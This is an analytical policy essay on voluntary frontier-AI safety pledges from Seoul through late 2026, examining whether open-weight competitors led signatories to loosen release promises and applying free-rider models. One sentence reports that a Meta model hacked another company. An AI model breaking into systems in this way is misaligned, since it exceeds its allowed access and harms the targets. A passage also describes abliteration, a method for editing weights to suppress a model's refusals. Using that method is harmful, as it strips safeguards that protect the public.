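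The evidence therefore shows that Anthropic dropped the promise partly because of competitors, but not that it had open-weight outsiders in mind. Anthropic names no company and says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". OpenAI, Google and xAI, all signatories, would fit its argument as well as DeepSeek or Moonshot would.

Outsiders could still have a large effect under the new policy. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

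If an outsider is a few months behind Anthropic and plans to publish its weights with few safeguards, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic no longer has a clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful. One such outsider could make both promises inapplicable even if all the other developers had excellent safeguards. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in cases like this, but the decision would be discretionary.

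Anthropic has committed to disclosing when it relies on this kind of reasoning. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain in a published risk report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risk.

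Anthropic releases no weights, so this concerns only training and closed deployment. It shows that competition can lead a signatory to withdraw a promise, but not that it has led one to publish a dangerous model.

### Foreign open models in the case for American ones

Mark Zuckerberg made the clearest appeal to outsiders' releases in an essay he published alongside Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. He writes that innovations spread between AI companies within months, so "even a two-month advantage" is very valuable. He warns that any policy that delays American releases, even by a month, could endanger American leadership "while letting foreign models race ahead".

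He asks the government to remove obstacles to American open models rather than block foreign ones, because blocking them would leave Americans with worse open models. He says foreign developers face fewer restrictions on training data, and he defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Zuckerberg's essay refers to "foreign" open models and names no Chinese developer, though it is often described as a response to Chinese models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, names DeepSeek and Moonshot. This reading is reasonable, since those companies publish some of the strongest foreign open models and Zuckerberg names China as a rival in building power plants and data centres.

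Zuckerberg comes close to making safety depend on competitors in two passages. He writes that society should be extremely careful about restricting what individuals can do with AI, "especially if other nations pursue less restrictive paths". He also accepts that American developers could take more time to reduce new risks when they are more than a few months ahead, but thinks that even a month's delay could be harmful when the lead is small. This resembles Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead, and neither would call for a delay if a foreign competitor were close behind.

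Zuckerberg thinks companies should keep reducing the biological and chemical weapons risks of their models, and adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That is looser than Meta's framework, which requires safeguards before release if a model could substantially contribute to an attack. The essay does not mention the framework, so it does not indicate that Meta planned to relax its thresholds.

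It also announces that Meta's independent directors will have new powers to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg says that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone. He may have had other reasons to promise more oversight that week. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier.

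The essay therefore documents that foreign competition was one of Meta's reasons for returning to open weights. When Meta released Muse Spark Open two months later, it said the model had met its thresholds. Any claim that Meta would have judged the same model more strictly if Chinese companies had published nothing is an inference.

The evidence is weaker for Amazon. It promoted Ergo in December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese open models, which suggests Chinese releases had created a market it wanted to enter. But it also said customers wanted to run and customise models on their own hardware, a reason that would apply without Chinese competition. Amazon did not say it had relaxed a safety requirement for Ergo.

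In these cases, only OpenAI used outsiders' models to help argue that a release was safe, in its safety assessment of gpt-oss. The comparison made the decision easier to defend, but OpenAI had also rated the retrained model below its "High" threshold, which was enough for release under its framework. It could therefore have released gpt-oss even if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had kept their weights private.

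### The American exemption for open weights

Outsiders' releases may also have influenced how the American government treats signatories. Under a 2026 executive order, the Trump administration set up a voluntary pre-release review of new frontier models. Quartz (2026) describes a 30-day review period and quotes Zuckerberg objecting in July that a delay of 30 or 60 days mattered because the field was moving quickly.

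*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported on 5 August that open-weight models from American companies were exempt from the review. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so the exact scope of the exemption and the reason for it are unclear.

Competition with Chinese open models is a likely motive, because the reported exemption is for American companies and would let them publish sooner. The administration may also have listened to the companies behind the open letter, which had appeared twelve days earlier. Both explanations are inferences from the timing and from who would benefit.

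Whatever the motive for the exemption, the government would review closed models, which their developers can monitor and withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can recall. This reverses the usual caution about open releases, for which Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks both call for extra tests.

The exemption does not release any company from the Seoul commitments, but it removes one outside check on a signatory's judgement. If the exemption still applied in October, Meta could publish Muse Spark Open without submitting it to the government for review, though that review had already been voluntary.

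### Has a signatory used a competitor clause to publish weights?

No signatory has publicly invoked a competitor clause to release weights it would otherwise have withheld. OpenAI is best placed to do so, but it rated gpt-oss below the level at which the clause would matter. Google has released the weights of only its weaker models, and Anthropic has released none.

OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, so the absence of one is fairly good evidence that the company has not used the exception. It could use the exception secretly only by breaking its own framework. Anthropic's use of a marginal risk argument would also be public, because its policy requires the company to explain any such reliance in its reports.

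A moving baseline is much harder to detect. If a company gives its model a lower risk rating because similar models are already public, it has no exception to announce, and outsiders would see only the final rating. To find out whether other companies' releases had affected the rating, they would need to know how the model performed against both a fixed baseline and current competitors. Meta could provide both results for Muse Spark Open in the full evaluation report it promised in October.

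## Have later pledges brought in the missing open-weight developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their promises partly because of less careful competitors. This justification would have been weaker if a later pledge had included those competitors, but no sponsor has produced such a pledge.

Companies have joined at least five more sets of voluntary commitments since Seoul. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among the named participants in any of the four that deal with safety. Neither are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

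### Five pledges and their members

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

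Mistral signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu took no public position.

In February 2026 the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit it hosted. Companies promised to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These promises don't restrict model releases, so the table below omits them.

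The White House accord, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Mark Zuckerberg drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but their companies didn't sign.

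French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan. The two lists agree on every company in the table.

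The Dumfries House Principles came out on 4 December 2026, after King Charles invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, ran the talks that followed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) also names Amazon, but as a contributor.

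The table covers the sixteen Seoul signatories that release weights and the three main outsiders.

| Developer | Seoul | EU code | White House | Paris Call | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | No position | No | No | Not named |
| Alibaba | No | No position | No | No | Not named |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No | Not named |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No position | No | No | Not named |
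| MiniMax | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| 01.AI | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| G42 | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not named |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Contributor |
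| Meta | Yes | Declined | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Dumfries House column is the least reliable, because neither Ditchley nor LaCasse gives a complete list. For the smaller companies, the EU column is based on the Commission's August 2025 list, so it would omit any company that signed later.

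### Every Asian and Gulf signatory dropped out

Ten of the sixteen open-weight signatories joined at least one later pledge. All ten are North American or European, although the governments at Seoul had celebrated a list of companies from four regions. The six that joined none have their headquarters in China, South Korea or Abu Dhabi.

Chinese participation therefore fell from three companies to none. None of the three is known to have withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, but the sponsor of each later pledge has had to gather a new list of signatories.

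A developer missing from the table did not necessarily refuse to sign. The executives who agreed to the White House accord all ran American companies, and no report suggests that anyone offered it to foreign ones. Stanciuc reports that about fifty people joined the Paris discussions by video and that China did not sign, but does not establish whether any Chinese company was invited.

Ditchley held a preparatory discussion with Chinese participants and leading AI researchers ahead of the Bletchley summit in 2023. The talks on the Dumfries House Principles were confidential, so Chinese experts may have taken part in them too, but the announcement mentions none.

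The EU code is a better test of willingness, because any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe can sign it. DeepSeek and Alibaba had already signed the Chinese industry pledge, so they were not opposed to safety pledges in general. They may have seen little benefit in signing the EU code, or not wanted to attract the attention of a foreign regulator.

The American and European companies are divided as well. OpenAI is the only open-weight developer that joined all four later pledges. Anthropic, which releases no weights, also joined all four. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in Washington but not in Paris, while Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed in Paris instead. Amazon signed neither. When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, neither the developer of the world's best open-weight model nor the developer of the best American one had joined either of the two newest agreements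 between companies and governments.

The Paris Call attracted some open-weight developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments, including Black Forest Labs, which publishes image generators, and Domyn, an Italian developer of language models. Neither competes with Moonshot or DeepSeek at the frontier. Hugging Face, another signatory, matters more because most people download open models from it, including many from the Chinese non-signatories. It could remove a dangerous model, but the Paris text places specific safety duties only on developers of frontier models, not on companies that host other developers' weights.

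### Smaller groups did not accept stronger limits

A small group can sometimes agree on stricter terms than a large one because fewer members have to consent. The White House signatories accepted more outside checking than the Seoul commitments require, but they did not repeat the promise to withhold a dangerous model.

| Pledge | Withholding a dangerous model | Outside review | Release of weights |
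|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Required above the company's own threshold | Company explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | No specific rule |
| EU code | Required if systemic risk is unacceptable | Generally required for systemic-risk models | Rules apply to downloadable models |
| White House | No duty reported | External auditor or evaluator | No rule reported |
| Paris Call | No duty | Support for independent evaluators, where appropriate | Risk of removed safeguards acknowledged |
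| Dumfries House | No duty reported | None reported | No rule reported |

Under the White House accord, companies promise four layers of control. They monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment. This includes checking for cyber, biological and chemical risks and making sure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

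This structure is more concrete than the Seoul text's because each company has to hire an outside reviewer. But an auditor who checks whether controls are working needs to know what level of risk they are supposed to prevent, and the four layers include no threshold. A company could set a high limit on acceptable risk and still pass its audit.

The accord is also a poor fit for open weights, because a developer cannot monitor downloaded copies. For Muse Spark Open or Nvidia's Nemotron models, an auditor could usefully examine only the tests and decisions that came before release. The four layers do not include a separate review before release.

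The Paris Call is the only one of the three pledges from late 2026 known to mention open weights. In it, frontier developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove or get around a model's safeguards. They also agree that it matters to deal with this risk without losing what makes open weights useful. The text gives the example of abliteration, a technique that identifies the internal pattern associated with a model's refusals and edits the weights to suppress it, often with no further training.

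Mentioning abliteration is an advance on the Seoul text, which does not address the problem, but acknowledging a risk does not commit Mistral or Cohere to any particular action. Elsewhere in the same list, developers make firmer commitments to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control". That wording excludes downloaded copies, which developers cannot shut down, although a shutdown mechanism would be most valuable for them.

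The Paris signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. Each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, so the Paris promise could require more in a country with demanding standards, but it adds very little in a country with none.

Dumfries House is the least demanding for its participants. According to LaCasse, developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. Ditchley also lists prudence at the frontier and sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly. An open-weight developer could endorse all of this and still disagree completely with a closed developer about what prudence requires.

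### How the EU code treats open weights

The EU code is much more specific. The Seoul text leaves open whether "deploy" covers publishing weights. Under the AI Act, which is the law behind the code, publishing weights counts as supplying the model, because a recital lists direct download among the ways a company can place a model on the market.

Under the Act, a company that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and business customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. This exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect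 the model against theft.

A company that has signed the safety chapter carries out these duties as the code sets out. It may put a model on the market only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Its safeguards must withstand attacks, and the code gives fine-tuning as an example. It must also take its release strategy into account. On a strict reading, these rules would prevent Mistral from publishing a model that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests.

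The EU code's rules on theft are looser. A signatory must protect a model's weights until it publishes them, but the code exempts any model less capable than one people can already download. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 may therefore have removed the security duty for every weaker model that a signatory was keeping private. An outsider's release can relax a signatory's obligations under this code too, and the signatory doesn't have to announce anything.

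The code also requires a safety framework, but signatories submit it to the Commission. They must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could therefore satisfy the code without publishing the kind of framework it promised at Seoul.

### The law applies to companies that sign nothing

The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Companies that ignore the code, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, still have to show compliance in some other way, and a developer of a systemic-risk model based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Meta, which did not sign the code, has the same duties as a signatory except that it does not have to use the code's particular methods.

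Whether the systemic-risk rules reach the Chinese models is less certain. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters a model uses for each token, a word or part of a word, and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

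6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. The same calculation for Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴. Later training stages add to these figures but probably don't triple them, so the models that made DeepSeek famous and brought Moonshot close to the frontier would both fall outside the presumption.

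Newer models may exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for K2. If Moonshot used the same proportion of parameters for each token and the same amount of training data, K3's training compute would be about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a quarter more data would put it over the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it.

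Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Voluntary pledges give no one comparable powers. These powers are limited against an outsider with open weights, because an order to withdraw a model can stop official downloads in Europe but leaves existing copies in place, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business.

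A developer can also exclude Europe from its licence, as Tencent did with Hunyuan-Large, whose licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. That may reduce Tencent's legal exposure, but it would do little to stop someone in Europe who wanted to misuse the model.

### The complaint that the pledges have no force

Critics think both the White House accord and the Paris Call are too weak. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race could reduce the harm. Duball quotes the remark in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits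 on risk.

Trump answered that the accord is "morally binding" and that companies understand they have to police themselves. He also argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, which is an awkward defence of an agreement that requires outside auditors. Zuckerberg defended it better, calling it "a start" that the whole industry could accept. The text quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does leave open whether to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

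Later events give Zuckerberg some support. The accord originally had no timetable, but nine weeks later the six companies agreed one with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

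Outsiders can check these duties, at least in part, which is also why Seoul's deadline for publishing frameworks proved useful. But the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and LaCasse writes that the consequences for a company that missed a deadline are unknown. Six of the Seoul signatories missed the Seoul deadline by at least ten months and faced no formal consequence.

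Macron defended the Paris Call by saying that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) similarly argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and it credits the Seoul commitments with laying some of the groundwork. That is a good argument for a broad agreement, but it counts against the Paris Call because neither Google, Meta nor any leading Chinese developer has signed it.

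The Ditchley principles avoid the objection because they are meant only to set out values and limits for judging future choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

Stronger penalties would address the critics' concerns only for companies that signed each pledge. If the White House fined its six signatories for missing an audit, Meta would have more reason to test its next open model carefully, but Moonshot could still release its next Kimi model on the same terms. Amazon, which has the strongest American open model, would also be unaffected.

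## Does the record fit the free-rider explanation?

Economists usually explain why some companies join a pledge and others don't by free riding. A company that holds back bears the burden alone, but everyone shares the benefit, so each company does best when the others hold back and it doesn't. On this view, Moonshot stayed outside the Seoul commitments to benefit from the signatories' restraint without holding back itself.

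The incentive to free-ride explains little of what happened after Seoul, because the signatories gave up so little that outsiders had almost nothing to free-ride on. The incentive is real, though, and would probably be a problem for a demanding pledge on open weights.

### Ten developers and a costly promise

Suppose ten developers each have a model that adds to a shared danger, such as an attack that would turn governments and the public against the whole industry. A developer that holds its model back loses business worth 35, but it also reduces the danger, and that reduction is worth 10 to each of the ten developers, including itself. The figures are invented, but the structure comes from the economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), which uses it to study treaties between countries.

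If *z* developers hold back, each of them ends up with 10*z* − 35, and each of the others with 10*z*.

| Developers that hold back | Result for each that holds back | Result for each that releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −25 | 10 |
| 3 | −5 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 9 | 55 | 90 |
| 10 | 65 | – |

The developers face a prisoners' dilemma. A developer that releases its model instead of holding it back saves 35 and loses 10, so it gains 25 whatever the others do. But if all ten release, each ends up with 0, when each would have had 65 if all had held back.

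The dilemma arises only if each developer gives up between 10 and 100 by holding back. If it gave up less than 10, each would hold back out of self-interest, and if it gave up more than 100, they would all be worse off even if everyone held back.

### Why agreements end up small or shallow

A court could solve the problem by imposing a fine of more than 25 on any developer that broke a promise to hold back. No court can do this to sovereign states, so Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines what countries can achieve when no third party enforces their agreement. Such an agreement lasts only if no member gains by leaving and the others would carry out their threats against a member that left.

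In the example, three signatories deciding together would not hold back, since each would lose 5, but four would, since each would gain 5. None of the four has a reason to leave, because the other three would then start releasing their models and its own gain would fall from 5 to 0. A fifth developer has no reason to join, because it gets 40 outside the agreement and would get 15 inside. Four developers therefore hold back while six free-ride, and the ten together gain 260 instead of the 650 they would gain if all held back.

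The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit, here 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5, so four. A higher cost therefore makes the agreement larger. If holding back costs 95, it is worthwhile only when all ten take part, so all ten sign because the agreement would end if anyone left. But each then gains only 5, for a total of 50. Barrett proves that, in general, all of the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

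FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a version in which ten countries also choose how much pollution to cut. Only three stay in the agreement, which achieves about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

Negotiators can get more members by asking less of them. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's theory as a choice between "broad but shallow" agreements and "deep but narrow" ones. Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that full membership does not prove that nobody is free-riding. Every country may sign and then contribute too little, because the members could not have enforced anything stronger.

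Barrett's main example is climate treaties. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he counts only four countries outside the UN's framework convention on climate change and finds perfect compliance, but the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required modest cuts from some countries. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was emitting 30% more than its target in 2005.

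The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is both broad and demanding. It bans trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, and rich members pay poor members' compliance costs. It also had an easier problem to solve, because the United States had little reason to wait for other countries. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites an American government estimate that the United States would gain $1,373 billion by phasing out the chemicals on its own, at a cost of $21 billion.

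Barrett warns against carelessly applying his results to companies, because courts can enforce lawful contracts between them. The Seoul commitments are not an enforceable contract, which makes them more like a treaty. But governments can regulate the companies in their jurisdictions, whether or not those companies have signed anything.

### The clause that Seoul lacks

Many treaties include a minimum-participation clause, which delays members' duties until enough parties have joined. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, write that almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications. Kyoto's emission limits became binding only after a substantial number of countries had ratified it. Some agreements also need a minimum membership to stay in force. FAO describes regional locust-control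 agreements that end if membership falls below three, unless the remaining members choose to continue.

Such a clause protects members from losing out by restraining themselves when too few others do. In the example, a clause requiring four members would let the first three sign without risking a loss of 5 each.

A clause requiring all ten developers to join would deter free-riding even more if they believed it would be enforced, because each would have to choose between 65 with an agreement and 0 without one. But if one refused, the other nine could still get 55 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to drop the clause. The one that refused would then get 90, so a developer that expects this is not deterred. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, therefore thinks these clauses may help countries coordinate more than they discourage free-riding. It notes that most agreements end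 up with more members than the minimum.

The Seoul commitments have no minimum-participation clause, so the first sixteen signatories took on their duties at once, whether or not DeepSeek or Alibaba ever joined. This helped the governments announce an agreement quickly, but a signatory that withheld a model had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. With such a clause, the companies could have waited for the missing developers, perhaps indefinitely, and some might have used the delay as an excuse not to publish a safety framework.

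### One open release supplies everyone

Barrett's example suits pollution, where the air is still cleaner if nine factories cut their emissions and a tenth does not. Open weights are different because people can copy one dangerous model as often as they like. If nine developers withhold their models and a tenth publishes one that is equally dangerous, an attacker can download that one.

Suppose restraint is now worth 100 to each developer if all ten withhold their weights, and nothing if even one publishes them. A developer that withholds its weights still gives up 35.

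| What the ten developers do | Result for each that holds back | Result for each that publishes |
|---|---|---|
| All hold back | 65 | – |
| Nine hold back, one publishes | −35 | 0 |
| All publish | – | 0 |

A developer that trusts the other nine should now hold back, because it gets 65 that way and 0 if it publishes. It has no temptation to free-ride, because it can't publish and still enjoy the safety that the others provide. But a developer that expects even one release should publish too, because holding back would lose it 35 and bring no safety. This is a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what the others do. Barrett distinguishes such games from the prisoners' dilemma and considers them easier to solve.

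They are easier only if every developer wants the shared outcome. A developer will publish regardless of what the others do if it would lose 120 instead of 35 by withholding, or if it thinks the danger is imaginary. If that developer can build a comparable model, the other nine have no safety reason to accept the loss from withholding, even if they would have preferred that everyone withhold.

Models differ in ability, so one developer's restraint can have some benefit even if others release their weights. If the best open developer holds back, the public gets the second-best model instead, and the benefit is the difference between the two. At the end of 2026 that difference was small, whichever of the two groups held back. A pledge on open weights that took effect once a set number of developers signed would therefore work poorly, because even fifty signatures would not be enough if Moonshot's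 was missing. The pledge would have to wait for every developer near the frontier to sign, and new ones keep appearing.

A developer can still free-ride commercially. If its rivals withhold their weights for safety reasons, it can publish its own and take the users they would have had, even though its release cancels the safety benefit of their restraint.

### What members of a chemical industry pledge did

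Two earlier voluntary programmes left enough data to examine what companies do after joining. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, created the older one, Responsible Care, in 1989. The industry's reputation had fallen badly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the programme.

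*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Its data came from the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Membership rose from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

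Members were larger and better known than non-members. They also polluted more for their size and sector, perhaps because polluters had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, but that test has little statistical power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during those years. The evidence that members improved more slowly is therefore weak, and the safest conclusion is that they improved no faster than non-members.

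The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. After 1990, yearly reductions grew by about eleven percentage points among non-members but only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, joining gave members some protection from criticism whether or not they changed anything.

The study covers one industry and mainly one kind of harm, and its models explain only a small part of the variation between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The programme also changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the industry had added a mandatory security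 programme with third-party verification.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation programme, which was backed by a government regulator that could shut down a plant. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* also lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of programmes that work. The Seoul commitments resemble early Responsible Care in having no required verification and no expulsions.

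### How companies kept their White House promises

The commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 are closer to Seoul's in subject and membership. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

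| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All sixteen companies | 53% |
| First seven signatories (July 2023) | 69% |
| Next eight signatories (September 2023) | 45% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body | 74% |
| Other companies | 41% |

OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average is somewhat inflated. Half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, but many of these still received full marks for watermarking.

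Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ because Palantir appears in the text among the companies with no points but has full marks in the score table. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Meta, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. These four publish many of their weights, so they had less reason than OpenAI to describe such protections. Any company may also have good reason to keep its security arrangements private.

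The scores measure disclosure, not compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, so a company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it. The study also does not compare signatories with companies that did not sign, and it has no scores from before the pledge. It therefore cannot show whether signing changed companies' behaviour, which King and Lenox were able to test.

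The paper suggests that companies that also signed the Seoul commitments are better at keeping promises of this kind. By its scores, those ten companies averaged 63%, and the other six about 37%. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' practices probably already fitted the pledge better. Companies may be more willing to sign a pledge that describes what they already do.

### Did anyone pay for restraint after Seoul?

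Free-riding can explain the Seoul record only if some signatories made a real sacrifice by withholding weights, and there is little sign that any did. More signatories were releasing weights in late 2026 than in May 2024, and more were releasing their strongest models. No signatory has said it kept a model's weights private because of the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic withholds all its weights, and Google and OpenAI withhold those of their best models. All three make money by selling access to these closed models, so withholding the weights costs them little. In the example's terms, their cost is far below 35 and may be negative.

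Meta is the signatory most likely to have given something up for the sake of caution. It kept the weights of Muse Spark private and was slow to release those of version 1.2. If caution caused the delay, Meta lost perhaps a month of downloads. But it also had commercial reasons to keep its earlier models closed, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered.

Developers that did not sign have prospered since 2024, but they were free-riding only if they gained from the signatories' restraint. The timing counts against this, because DeepSeek took the lead among open models in January 2025, when Meta, a signatory, was still publishing the best models it had. Moonshot may have won some users in mid-2026 who would have preferred an open Muse Spark, though no published figures show how many.

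The theory also implies that companies should leave, or refuse to join, when too many capable rivals have not signed. No signatory is known to have withdrawn. Four companies joined in February 2025, less than three weeks after DeepSeek-R1 showed how capable a non-signatory's model could be. No developer has publicly cited rivals' absence as its reason for not signing, although companies seldom explain such decisions.

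The coordination version of the example fits the record slightly better. Once a capable outsider publishes, the others have less reason to hold back, and several signatories released the weights of their best models after DeepSeek's rise. But ordinary competition would produce the same pattern. Amazon and Mistral said they released weights because of what customers wanted, and a company with no interest in safety would have given the same reasons.

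### The pledge asked for too little

A simpler explanation is that the Seoul commitments were too weak to be worth evading, because they let companies set their own limits. This explains why no signatory withdrew and why open-weight releases continued as before.

Free-riding is a weaker explanation for why some developers did not sign. If signing required so little, DeepSeek and Alibaba could have signed too. But signing may also have offered them little. Praise from the British and South Korean governments was probably worth less to a company in Hangzhou than to one in London or San Francisco, and a Chinese pledge gave DeepSeek and Alibaba a similar way to show good intentions at home.

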